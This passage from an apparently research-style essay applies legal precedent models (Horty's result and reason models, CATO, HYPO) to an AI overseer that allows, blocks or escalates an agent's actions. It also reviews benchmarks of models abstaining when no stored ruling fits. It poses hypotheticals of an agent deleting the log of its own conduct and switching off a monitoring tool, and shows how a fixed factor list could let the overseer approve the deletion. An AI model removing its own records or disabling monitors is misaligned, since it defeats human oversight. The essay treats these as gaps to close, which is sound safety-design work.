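| a2: a backup exists | b2: the action touches credentials |
| a3: the action runs in a test environment | b3: the action affects third parties |

The two human rulings then look like this:

- **P1** is {a1, a2, b1}. The human allowed it, and the reason was {a2}.
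- **P2** is {a1, b1, b3}. The human blocked it, and the reason was {b3}.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete some backed-up data at the user's request, this time in a test environment. The new case is {a1, a2, a3, b1}. It has both of P1's factors for allowing, and its only factor for blocking was also present in P1. P1 therefore forces the overseer to allow the deletion. P1 did not involve a test environment, but that difference only strengthens the case for allowing.

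A precedent can also bind when a case includes an unfamiliar fact. If an action has all of P2's factors and also touches credentials, the overseer must block it under P2. Nobody has ruled on credentials, but touching them can only strengthen the case for blocking, and a human would have blocked the action even without that fact.

Now suppose the agent proposes to delete backed-up data without being asked. The case is {a2, b1}. P1 does not force a decision, because the user's request was one of the factors in its favour and this case lacks it. P2 does not force a block, because no third party is affected. The result model leaves the overseer free to decide either way.

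### The reason model

Horty's reason model, unlike the result model, takes into account why the human decided as they did. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact version in which a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and a reason. The reason is some or all of the factors that favoured the winning side.

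By giving that reason, the decision-maker ranks it above all the opposing factors in the case. If the reason is X and the opposing factors are L, the ruling implies:

Y > Z, for every set Y of winning-side factors that includes X, and every set Z drawn from L

Here ">" means "outweighs". If a backup outweighs a deletion, a backup and a test environment together also outweigh it. A reason that outweighs two objections together also outweighs each of them alone.

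A store of rulings is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors above another and also the second above the first. A new ruling is permissible only if adding it keeps the store consistent. A precedent forces an outcome when the opposite ruling would create an inconsistency, whatever reason the decision-maker gave for it.

The two rulings on deletions imply these rankings, along with others that follow from them:

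- From P1: {a2} > {b1}. A backup outweighs the deletion of data.
- From P2: {b3} > {a1}. An effect on third parties outweighs the user's request.

In the test-environment case, {a1, a2, a3, b1}, the only possible reason for blocking is {b1}. Blocking would rank {b1} above {a1, a2, a3}, and therefore above {a2}. But P1 ranks {a2} above {b1}, so blocking would make the store inconsistent. The overseer must therefore allow the action, as it must under the result model.

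The outcome is different for the unrequested deletion, {a2, b1}. Blocking it would again mean ranking {b1} above {a2}, which contradicts P1, so under the reason model the overseer must allow it. Under the result model, the decision is still open. The human who decided P1 gave the backup as the whole reason, and this case has the backup too, with no objections beyond those in P1.

Neither model forces an outcome for the deletion that involves credentials, {a1, a2, b1, b2}, because nobody has compared credentials with anything. Both models also assume that the store starts out consistent, but Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) point out in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* that real bodies of precedent are sometimes inconsistent.

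### What the stated reason adds

A precedent binds more new cases when its stated reason includes fewer factors. If the human who decided P1 had given {a1, a2} as the reason, the ruling would have established only that a request and a backup together outweigh a deletion. The unrequested deletion would then be open under both models. Liu and colleagues note that the reason model becomes the result model when every ruling's reason includes all the factors for the winning side.

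A court's stated reason can make a precedent useful in a later case where it would otherwise be easy to distinguish. Bench-Capon discusses *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink, Lynchburg Lemonade. The court accepted that the recipe could be a trade secret even if others could easily copy it. The plaintiff had taken security measures, and the product was unique. Under the result model, a later plaintiff with security measures but an ordinary product could not rely on *Mason*, because one favourable factor is missing. But the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed ease of copying. Bench-Capon therefore takes the court to have ranked security measures alone above ease of copying, which would help the later plaintiff.

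This depends on reading the court's silence as a judgement that uniqueness did not matter. The same problem would arise with human reviewers of an AI system. A reviewer who writes "allowed, there's a backup" may have taken for granted that the user requested the deletion. Under the reason model, the overseer would then have to allow deletions that nobody requested, because of a decision by someone who never considered them.

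One remedy is to ask reviewers whether the reason they gave would have been enough by itself. Another is to add a factor that counts against acting without a request. The list above has no such factor, and, as in CATO, the absence of a1 does not count against an action. With the new factor, P1 would no longer force the overseer to allow the unrequested deletion, because P1 did not contain that factor.

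Stated reasons also limit which reasons a later decision-maker can give. Liu and colleagues take the facts of Bench-Capon's two precedents and suppose that the plaintiff won *Deceived* because of the deception and the defendant won *NoMeasures* because of the disclosure to outsiders. A court could then find for the plaintiff in *Bribed*, but it could not give bribery as its only reason, because the secret in *Bribed* was also disclosed and, under *NoMeasures*, disclosure outweighs bribery. The court would have to cite the security measures, alone or together with the bribe. An overseer that must give reasons for its rulings could therefore reach a permissible verdict but contradict its precedents in the reason it gives.

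### From facts to factors

None of this helps if the factors are wrong. Bench-Capon and Atkinson divide deciding a case into stages, from facts to factors, then to issues, then to an outcome. They observe that researchers have paid less attention to the first stage than to the others.

In the earlier example, someone has to decide whether a three-week-old backup that contains only some of the files counts as a2. If it does, P1 forces the overseer to allow the deletion; otherwise, P1 doesn't force either outcome. In HYPO, the age of the backup could be a dimension, which would leave room to argue about how old is too old. With factors, the person or model that describes the case draws that line before the comparison starts.

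An incomplete list is worse. Without b2, the credentials deletion would be described as {a1, a2, b1}, the same as P1, and both models would force the overseer to allow it. The overseer would reason correctly and still commit to the wrong decision, because the list had no entry for the fact that should have stopped it.

### Rule, ranking or analogy

Legal philosophers disagree about what in a past decision is binding. Horty explains the dispute with two parents, Jack and Jo, who treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her homework and chores but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve and hasn't done his homework, asks Jack for the same thing.

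On the strictest view, which Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend, Jo has made a rule that children of nine or over may stay up. The rule covers Max, so he gets his television unless someone with the authority to do so overrules the decision. An overseer that followed this view would read P1 as "allow deletions with a backup" and apply it to the credentials deletion. The overseer would be predictable, but the human's wording would settle questions that the human never considered.

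Many others, including Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer, think that a later decision-maker may narrow the rule. On this view, Jack can say that children of nine or over may stay up unless they haven't done their homework. But if Jack can rewrite Jo's rule, it is not obvious how it constrains him at all.

Raz replies that the usual limits on distinguishing still hold, so Jack may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still support Jo's decision. Jack may not replace the rule with "girls may stay up", because that would allow a seven-year-old girl to stay up, and Jo's rule excluded her. He also may not require children to have finished dinner, because Emma hadn't.

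Horty thinks this answer raises the question of why Jack, if he believes he can improve the rule, should be allowed to improve it only in these ways. His own answer, which builds on a proposal by Grant Lamond, is that the earlier decision-maker's assessment of the reasons binds later ones, and the wording of the rule matters less. Jo ranked Emma's age above the unfinished dinner, so Jack may not refuse another nine-year-old only because of an unfinished dinner. But she did not rank age above unfinished homework, so Jack remains free to decide that question.

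The two accounts permit the same decisions, a result Horty also presents in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*. For example, a human could block the credentials deletion by changing P1's rule to "allow deletions with a backup, unless they touch credentials". The new rule is narrower but still supports P1. The only exception available to block the unrequested deletion would be "unless they delete data". P1 also involved deleting data, so the changed rule would no longer support P1.

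Raz and Horty therefore differ about why precedent binds, but an overseer could use either account and get the same answers. Horty's has a practical advantage because it separates distinguishing a ruling from overruling it. Blocking the credentials deletion would distinguish P1, because it is consistent with everything the human ranked, while blocking the unrequested deletion would overrule P1. An overseer can check which it is about to do, and a developer could allow only people to overrule.

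Others see precedent as analogy, in which a judge compares whole cases and needs neither a rule nor a ranking. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer cited AI research, including Ashley and Rissland's work on HYPO, to argue that rules can represent analogy. A critic quoted in *Aarm Wrestling* says Brewer misread that research.

The critic has a point, since HYPO keeps its cases whole and argues from them without first extracting a rule. But Ashley and Rissland chose its thirteen dimensions in advance, and those determine which similarities the program can detect. Any two cases are alike in some respect, so analogy can't constrain anyone until something like these dimensions limits which similarities count. Even with good dimensions, the most on-point case may differ from the new one in a way that matters. An overseer can use analogy to find the precedents worth checking, but it needs a stricter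 test, such as one of Horty's, to tell whether any of them binds.

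## When do the stored precedents leave a case undecided?

When Horty's models leave a case open, a judge has to choose the outcome. An overseer can escalate such a case to humans, because no human has yet made that choice.

### Testing whether either outcome is forced

In *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) use the result model this way in software meant to help people spot dishonest web shops. The program labels a new case "pro" if a precedent forces the favourable outcome, "contra" if one forces the unfavourable outcome, and "undecided" otherwise.

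The deletion that involves credentials has the factors {a1, a2, b1, b2}. P1 doesn't force the overseer to allow it, because the case has a factor for blocking besides b1, namely b2. P2 doesn't force the overseer to block it, because no third parties are affected. So the result model leaves the case undecided.

For the reason model, we try out possible rulings and check whether any of them contradicts the rankings that P1 and P2 established.

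| Possible ruling | Main ranking it would add | Conflict with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, because of the backup | {a2} > {b1, b2} | None |
| Block, because of the credentials | {b2} > {a1, a2} | None |
| Block, because the action deletes data | {b1} > {a1, a2} | P1 ranks {a2} above {b1} |

A human could allow or block the deletion without contradicting anyone, so the overseer should escalate. Credentials distinguish the case from P1.

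The last row matters once the reviewer has answered. A reviewer who blocks the action and writes only "it deletes data" has contradicted P1, probably by accident. The software can flag the conflict and prompt the reviewer for the real reason before storing the ruling.

Checking a ruling this way takes little computation. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto proves that it is enough to compare the proposed ruling with each stored one at most twice. With CATO's 26 factors, comparing every set of reasons for one side with every set for the other would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, comparisons.

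### How much two rulings decide

Each of the six factors in the deletion example can be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible cases. The table shows how many of them P1 and P2 decide. Every factor that is free to vary doubles the count.

| | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| P1 forces "allow" | a1 and a2 present, b2 and b3 absent; a3 and b1 vary: 4 cases | a2 present, b2 and b3 absent; a1, a3 and b1 vary: 8 cases |
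| P2 forces "block" | b1 and b3 present, a2 and a3 absent; a1 and b2 vary: 4 cases | b3 present, a2 and a3 absent; a1, b1 and b2 vary: 8 cases |
| Decided | 8 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Open | 56 of 64 | 48 of 64 |

An overseer that escalated every open case would therefore send nearly everything to a human at first. Some of those escalations would be unnecessary. For example, if the user asks for an action and nothing on the list counts against it, the case is {a1}. Neither precedent decides it, because no reviewer has ruled on a case that harmless.

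A developer could add a rule that a case with factors on only one side is decided for that side. Under the reason model, this would settle six more cases. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a stronger device, the knockout factor, which by its nature outweighs everything on the other side. In trade-secret law, for example, a plaintiff who has waived confidentiality loses on that issue even with a formal non-disclosure agreement. Making b3 a knockout factor would decide half of the 64 cases, but on the developer's authority, and it would cover combinations of factors that no reviewer has considered.

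Each ruling on an open case also adds to coverage. Suppose the human blocks the credentials deletion because of the credentials. Under the reason model, the overseer must then block any action that touches credentials unless it runs in a test environment. That covers 16 cases, four of which P2 already decided, so the number of decided cases rises from 16 to 28. If the human instead allows the deletion because of the backup, the number rises to 24.

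Longer lists of factors make it harder for precedents to cover every case. Bench-Capon notes that 26 factors allow so many possible cases that, under the result model, someone can nearly always find a difference that lets them avoid following a precedent. He proposes applying precedents to one issue at a time. Each node in his hierarchy of issues and factors has at most five others directly beneath it, so at most 32 rulings would settle it. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole hierarchy, because some of them apply to several nodes.

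An overseer could split the credentials deletion in the same way. P1 would settle whether data loss is a concern, and the human would only have to consider security. But the same fact sometimes affects both issues, and an overseer that judges them separately could miss this. For example, a backup that contains a readable copy of the password protects the data but makes the credentials less secure.

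### Coverage in a real store

Counting possible cases does not tell us how often each one comes up. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tested the result model on real decisions by medical experts at the Dutch driving-licence office, who judge whether applicants are fit to drive. The researchers had more than 30,000 of these decisions. The precedents forced exactly one outcome in 2,926 of 7,630 test cases (38%), so a strict overseer would have escalated the other 62%.

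When the precedents did not force a single outcome, one version of the system copied the decision in the most similar past case. The published figures imply that this matched the expert's decision about 90% of the time, compared with about 94% when the precedents forced an outcome. So the most similar precedent can be a good guide to what a human would decide even when the case is formally open.

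This is a serious objection to escalating every open case. But even a good prediction of what a reviewer would say doesn't have the authority of a ruling, and here the predictions were wrong for about one applicant in ten. How much that matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer might accept the prediction for a reversible action but probably shouldn't for deleting credentials, especially since these predictions came from a large store of decisions about one narrow question.

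### When precedents conflict

The test has to look for precedents on both sides. Odekerken and colleagues' basic procedure goes through the store and returns the outcome of the first precedent that forces one. They assume that the store is consistent, which they consider reasonable when its users control what goes into it. In an inconsistent store, the answer could depend on the order of the precedents.

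Inconsistency may be common. Of the 15,843 past decisions from the driving-licence office that the researchers could compare in this way, only 54.5% were consistent with the rest. For each of the others, some precedent forced the opposite outcome.

Suppose a second reviewer sees a deletion with exactly the same factors as P1 and blocks it because it deletes data. Call this ruling P3. The store now ranks a backup above a deletion and a deletion above a backup. Horty's original consistency test can't distinguish between possible rulings here, because every one of them would leave the store inconsistent.

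Horty suggests that when a store of precedents already contains contradictions, a new ruling must not add any more. Canavotto develops this suggestion and proves that, under this rule, every case still falls into exactly one of three groups: the decision-maker must rule one way, must rule the other way, or may do either.

In another case with P1's factors, the overseer may either allow or block the deletion, so it should escalate. If the same deletion runs in a test environment, Canavotto's rule requires the overseer to allow it, because P1 then applies with even more force. P3 does not support blocking, because the second reviewer never rejected a deletion that also had a test environment in its favour.

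The logic is sound, but I would not expect every developer to follow it here.

Two reviewers have disagreed about the basic case, possibly because of a fact that neither description mentions. Escalating would give someone a chance to find that fact.

Canavotto also suggests that when both rulings contradict some precedents and have support from others, the better ruling is the one with fewer precedents against it and at least as many for it. That could help a judge who has to decide, but an overseer that chose by counting precedents would hide the reviewers' disagreement from the people who could resolve it.

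Courts have other ways to resolve conflicts. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) model a principle based on which court made each decision and when. They first set aside precedents overruled by a court with the power to do so, and those decided *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. An overseer could do something similar if its store recorded who made each ruling, when, and which earlier rulings that person had seen. If the second reviewer had not seen P1, the developer could ask them to reconsider.

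### When facts are missing

Sometimes the overseer cannot apply the test yet because some facts are unknown. Odekerken and colleagues consider every way those facts could turn out. If the precedents give the same answer each time, the case is stable and further investigation is pointless. If the answer varies, the program identifies which facts are worth checking.

In one of their examples, a web shop has no trustmark (a seal from a certifying company) and has received six complaints. Nobody has established whether it has a page of terms and conditions, or whether its advertised payment method works. If the payment method does not work, a precedent forces the unfavourable outcome. If it does work, the case is undecided. Both results hold whether or not the terms exist, so an investigator should test the payment method and can ignore the terms.

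The same reasoning tells an overseer whether to investigate or escalate.

| What the overseer knows | What it doesn't know | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a deletion; no credentials or third parties are involved | Whether a backup exists | Check for a backup, because P1 decides the case if there is one |
| The same, and a backup exists | Whether this is a test environment | Allow the action, because P1 decides it either way |
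| The same, with a backup, but the action touches credentials | Whether this is a test environment | Escalate, because the case is open either way |

The last row is what Odekerken and colleagues call "stable-undecided". More facts of the kind already listed would not help the overseer, although the human may still want to know them.

For this to work, the description has to separate facts that someone has ruled out from facts that nobody has checked. Prakken examines a related distinction, between absent and negated factors, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. If b2 is missing from a description, the overseer may have looked for credentials and found none, or it may never have looked.

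The facts of old rulings can also be uncertain, and *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* extends the approach to such precedents. If the record of P1 does not show whether the files contained credentials, the overseer should not assume that they didn't.

### A relevant fact that no factor names

Suppose the user asks the agent to clear out old files, and one of them is the log of the agent's own conduct. There is a backup, and the deletion involves no credentials and affects no third parties. The case is {a1, a2, b1}, exactly like P1, so under both models the overseer must allow it.

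A human might well object. The backup keeps the data from being lost, but the people who check on the agent may look only at the live log. The reviewer in P1 never considered how letting an agent remove the record of its own actions would affect oversight. This is a coverage gap, but the overseer treats it as a settled case.

The models cannot detect the mistake, because they receive only the set of factors. Two situations with the same set must get the same result, even if they differ in a way that the person or program describing them left out. The test for an open case uses the same description, so it cannot recover the missing fact either.

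Adding precedents does not help and can make the problem worse. With only P1 and P2 in the store, the overseer escalates most kinds of case for other reasons, and a human reviewing one may notice something not on the list. As the store grows, more combinations have forced outcomes and fewer cases reach a human. An overseer with a ruling for all 64 combinations would never escalate, however strange the action.

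A fixed list may often be incomplete. At the driving-licence office, experts use free-text fields for observations that do not fit the standard entries, and 14,741 of the 30,584 stored decisions contained such a field. Nouwens and colleagues did not apply the result model to those cases because they could not rank free text as more or less favourable. An overseer could have a similar field for "anything else that might matter" and escalate whenever it is not empty. It would then escalate the case involving the log, provided that whoever fills in the description realises that the log matters.

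Conflicting rulings can also suggest that the list of factors is missing something. If a human blocks the deletion of the log, the store will contain two cases with identical factors and opposite outcomes. But the overseer would have allowed this deletion without asking, so people would discover the conflict only if they also reviewed some of the cases that the overseer considers settled.

### Building norms one ruling at a time

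Escalating open cases also gives an overseer a way to acquire norms. Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit propose building up a machine's norms the way common-law courts build up law, and discuss a robot childminder as a possible application. Canavotto summarizes their project in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 research seminar.

*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes the legal process as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Likewise, nobody has to write a complete set of rules for an overseer in advance. Different people can rule on real cases, and each ruling adds a ranking that later rulings must respect.

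A robot working for Jack and Jo, the parents in Horty's example, could follow Jo's decision about Emma when another nine-year-old leaves dinner unfinished. Nobody has ruled on unfinished homework, so when Max asks to stay up before finishing his, the robot should ask a parent.

One objection is that the result depends on who describes the cases. If nobody has given the robot a factor for homework, Max's case shows nothing against him. The person who assigns the factors also decides which side each one favours and when it applies, such as whether a three-week-old backup counts as a2.

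This problem arose in the driving-licence study. Nouwens and colleagues used correlations in the data to work out which values favoured which outcome, and had an expert correct the results. Some of the wrong predictions still came from a value ranked the wrong way round.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which proposes a design for AI agents that act on explicit reasons, is more optimistic. It argues that what counts as a reason is usually stable across settings. For example, harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport. It also argues that new settings may add considerations that defeat old reasons, but that these extend the existing set without undermining it. If so, a list of factors would be easier to maintain, but the overseer might still act before anyone notices a new consideration.

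People can at least add a missing factor when they notice one. In *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, Odekerken and Bex propose a classification system in which a human analyst can correct the factors in a case and add new ones. Suppose a reviewer adds b4, "the action deletes a record of the agent's conduct". The log deletion then has the factors {a1, a2, b1, b4}, and P1 no longer decides it.

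The new factor doubles the number of possible cases to 128. P1 and P2 decide 24 of these under the reason model, so coverage falls from 25% to 19% and the overseer will escalate more often for a while. Someone must also check whether b4 was present in the earlier cases, which is possible only if the store kept the original records.

### Factor hierarchies

A hierarchy of factors might let old rulings cover new kinds of fact. Suppose a human blocked an agent from switching off a monitoring tool because doing so would reduce human oversight. If "reduces oversight" is an abstract factor, a developer can place b4 beneath it, and the earlier ruling may then apply to the log.

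Researchers disagree about whether abstract factors should determine which outcomes precedent forces. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, argues that they should only help to explain a decision. He points out that some cases are decided when the model uses the hierarchy but open when it uses only the basic factors, and that the reverse is true of others. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version of the reason model in which abstract factors do determine which outcomes are forced.

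Bench-Capon mainly worries that basic factors can support the same abstract factor with different strengths. For example, switching off a monitor and deleting an old log both reduce oversight, but switching off the monitor probably reduces it much more. A ruling against switching off the monitor should therefore not automatically settle whether the log may be deleted. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that the hierarchical result model avoids his criticisms when it is properly applied to his examples.

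The choice of model changes which cases an overseer treats as gaps. While the dispute continues, a cautious developer could use the hierarchy to find relevant precedents and still have the overseer escalate when only an abstract factor connects them to the new case. Under either model, someone has to recognise that the file is a log of the agent's conduct before the hierarchy can be applied to it.

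### Working from the text of past cases

Another reply is to keep the past cases as text and look for factors only when a new case arrives. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list every factor in advance, because new cases bring new ones. The paper assigns a language model to each past case. Each model takes the new case's factors and judges whether they cover the situation in its past case and, if so, which of them were present. A formal procedure then determines the result.

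This removes much of the work of updating the store. If someone lists b4 for the log deletion, the models can check the original text of P1 and P2 for it. But someone still has to list b4, because the method starts from a new case whose factors are already known. In tests on invented credit-card applications, the method did better than putting all the cases into a single prompt only when the new case had many factors.

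The formal procedure is also a poor fit for escalation, because it always returns an outcome. In one example, the bank has rejected an applicant with a limited credit history and approved another who had a limited history and an insufficient income but long, steady employment. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The procedure rejects the application. Horty's models would leave the case open, because nobody has decided whether a good relationship outweighs a limited history.

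Some rulings cannot be described in terms of factors. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, observes that many cases depend on what a rule means. In 2011, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court had to decide whether a company "incurs" a cost when it bears the cost or when it documents it and records it in its books. The court chose the second reading. A reviewer may similarly have to decide whether a copy on the same disk counts as a "backup".

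Araszkiewicz stores such a case with the disputed expression, the readings that the court accepted and rejected, and the arguments for them. Anyone who relies on the case must then answer several questions, including whether the shared feature is relevant and whether the two provisions serve the same goal. The question about goals could expose the problem with the log, because the reviewer in P1 wanted to prevent data loss, while a rule about the agent's log would exist to keep its conduct open to inspection. An overseer that compared those goals would have a reason to escalate even though the listed factors match.

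## Can language models tell when nothing they have stored applies?

The formal tests for an undecided case work because a program runs them on facts that someone has already listed. In a working overseer, a language model often has to read the case and find the relevant rulings itself. Legal citations offer a direct test of whether a model notices that none of the available options fits.

### When the right answer is missing

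American judges often follow a citation with a short note giving the earlier case's holding, or what the court decided. In the CaseHOLD dataset, that note is removed and a model must choose the holding from five candidates. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

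In one of these items, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better in hindsight. The substituted holding sounds related but concerns a remedy that someone failed to pursue in time. All six ordinary text-generating language models in the study chose it.

An overseer faces much the same choice when it searches its store for a ruling that covers an action. Picking a holding when none is right corresponds to a wrong commitment by the overseer, and answering "none" when the right holding is there corresponds to a needless escalation.

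The study compared the six text-writing models, which it calls generative, with four decision models. A decision model uses a large language model but does not write text. The user gives it a situation and a question with fixed options, and it returns a probability for each option. For example, if asked which ruling covers the credentials deletion, it might give 55% to P1, 5% to P2 and 40% to "neither". An overseer could escalate whenever "neither" passes a threshold set by its developer, such as 20%. The company TypeSafe released the first of these models, Jev, in September 2026, and trains it so that its probabilities match how often its answers are right.

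| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
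| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right answer. Jev picked one in only 30% of those items, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the items that had a right answer.

Jev has a low rate of wrong commitments partly because it answers "none" readily in general. Given two items, one with the right holding and one without, Jev assigns the higher probability of "none" to the item without it 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. pplx-decider does so 89% of the time, even though it commits wrongly far more often than Jev. A user could make pplx-decider more cautious by lowering its threshold for answering "none".

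The first error rate can be misleading on its own. Before any training for the task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked a holding in only 21.8% of the items without a right answer, fewer than any model in the table. But it answered "none" for 58.1% of the items that had one. Demir then trained it on 10,000 labelled examples. Needless escalations fell to 7.2%, wrong commitments rose to 38.1%, and its score on the two-item comparison went from 66% to 89%. So even a small model can learn much of this skill. A developer could make similar examples from a store of rulings by removing the ruling that decided a past case and making "none" the correct answer.

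How useful these error rates are depends on how often gaps occur. In the test, 31% of items had no right answer. If only 50 of an overseer's 1,000 cases were gaps and the rates stayed the same, Jev would flag 35 gaps and 249 ordinary cases. Gemini would flag 31 gaps and 40 ordinary cases.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also combined the two kinds of model. Under one policy, the agreement gate, the system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same answer, and otherwise sends the item to a person. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of items, which includes picking the wrong holding when the right one was present. The gate cut that to 9.4%. Needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of items, and the second model added about 1% to the price. People would see more than 12.7% of items, because that figure excludes reviews of items that had no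 right answer.

On the remaining 9.4%, both models chose the same wrong holding, so a check for agreement cannot catch the error.

Whether the gate is worth having depends on k, the cost of a wrong citation relative to a needless review:

total cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

For every 100 items, that gives:

| k | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
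| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The gate is worth using once a wrong citation is considered slightly worse than a needless review. When the two are considered equally bad, a decision model alone does nearly as well as anything else, and d1-ultra makes about as many wrong citations as Gemini at a thirtieth of the price. At k = 5, some combination of the two kinds of model was best for every pair tested. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

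Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research and argues that the lawyer using the tool should set it. An overseer would need different values for different actions, since a mistake about credentials usually does far more harm than one about a temporary file.

### How far the citation test carries over

The generative models in the study were inexpensive, ran with little or no reasoning, and could reply only with the letter of an option. More capable models with time to reason may do better, although Demir cites a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The study used one prompt for each kind of model and covered only American case law.

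It also created gaps only by removing the right answer, whereas real legal authority can also fail because a later court overruled it or because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction. Each CaseHOLD item has a correct answer that a judge wrote down. An overseer's cases may not have one, since people can disagree about whether a ruling on one deletion covers another.

The test was easier for the models in one respect, because every item listed "none" as an option. Several of the rubric and precedent systems described earlier have no such option.

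### Telling a model to stop

A written instruction to stop may not be enough either. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) had models write three-step arguments like HYPO's. They instructed the models to stop if a case had no factors in common with the precedent, since there was then nothing to build an argument on. Most of the models wrote an argument anyway.

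Anyone can find this gap by comparing two short lists and seeing that they have no items in common. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models need to get much better at following instructions about what not to do before lawyers can rely on them for serious argument. An overseer's developer could avoid the problem by having an ordinary program compare the lists first and call the model only if they share an item.

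### Finding differences and judging which matter

A later study, *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026), tests finding differences between cases separately from weighing them. It gave six models from 2025 three tasks on generated pairs of trade-secret cases, each with four of CATO's factors. In the first, the model listed every distinction between a new case and a precedent. In the second, it used CATO's hierarchy of factors and issues to judge whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay one distinction. In the third, it listed all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side could not downplay.

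| Task | Five reasoning models | One model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List every distinction | 100% | 100% |
| Judge one distinction | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

The perfect score is the most important result for deciding whether to escalate. Under the result model, a precedent forces its outcome exactly when there are no distinctions. A model that can list distinctions without error can therefore tell whether a precedent decides a case, if the descriptions of both cases are correct. The harder tasks matter if a developer wants the overseer to escalate less by ignoring distinctions that make no difference.

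The low scores on the last task partly reflect strict marking, because an answer counted only if the whole list was right. But GPT-5 judged single distinctions correctly 92% of the time, and two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If it judged each one separately with that accuracy, it would get the whole list right at least 52% of the time. It did so only 23% of the time, so something else goes wrong when it has to keep track of all the distinctions together.

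In one error, the open model gpt-oss-120b treated the defendant's identical product as a significant difference from the precedent. It had overlooked another fact in the precedent, the defendant's use of invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue. An overseer that made this mistake would escalate a case over a difference that another fact offset. If it instead overlooked a significant distinction, it would follow a precedent it should have questioned. The scores do not separate these two kinds of error.

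Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to write more reasoning when they got the answer wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 wrote 45% more. Long reasoning would not work as a warning sign for every model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong. Models may also have written more just because some cases were harder.

### Reading the facts

Those tasks started from lists of factors, but an overseer has to identify the factors from a description of the case. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small language models. They used nearly 7,900 short passages written by a language model, most of them built around a single factor. As a model processes a passage, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether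 a factor was present.

The classifiers separated the passages almost perfectly for every factor in every model. However, a classifier that used only the passages' words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result may depend on telltale vocabulary. The experiment examined the models' internal states without asking the models to name the factors, so it cannot show that they would report what their activations contain.

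The labels on the passages are better evidence that models can assign factors. One language model checked each passage against all 26 definitions, and another settled disagreements. People then checked 220 passages without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched the labels on 217. That is impressive, but the researchers had kept only passages in which the models confirmed the intended factor, which removed many of the hard ones. Real cases are also longer, contain several factors at once, and involve disputed facts.

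Models may have particular trouble telling closely related facts apart. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single indicator both that someone *could* reverse-engineer a product and that someone *had*. An overseer that similarly confused "the agent could make a backup" with "a backup exists" would apply P1 to deletions that nobody could undo.

Finding a listed factor is also easier than noticing a fact that should be on the list. Zhang and Ashley's classifiers learned from examples of each of the 26 factors, so they could not have found a new one. If an overseer's list has no factor covering an agent's own log, recognising every listed factor perfectly would not help it notice that the log is relevant.

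### Checking a rubric for gaps

Some tools look for gaps in the rubric itself. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes task-specific rubrics. In one step, a language model breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and labels each one as covered, partially covered or uncovered by the current rubric. The system then writes new criteria for whatever is missing.

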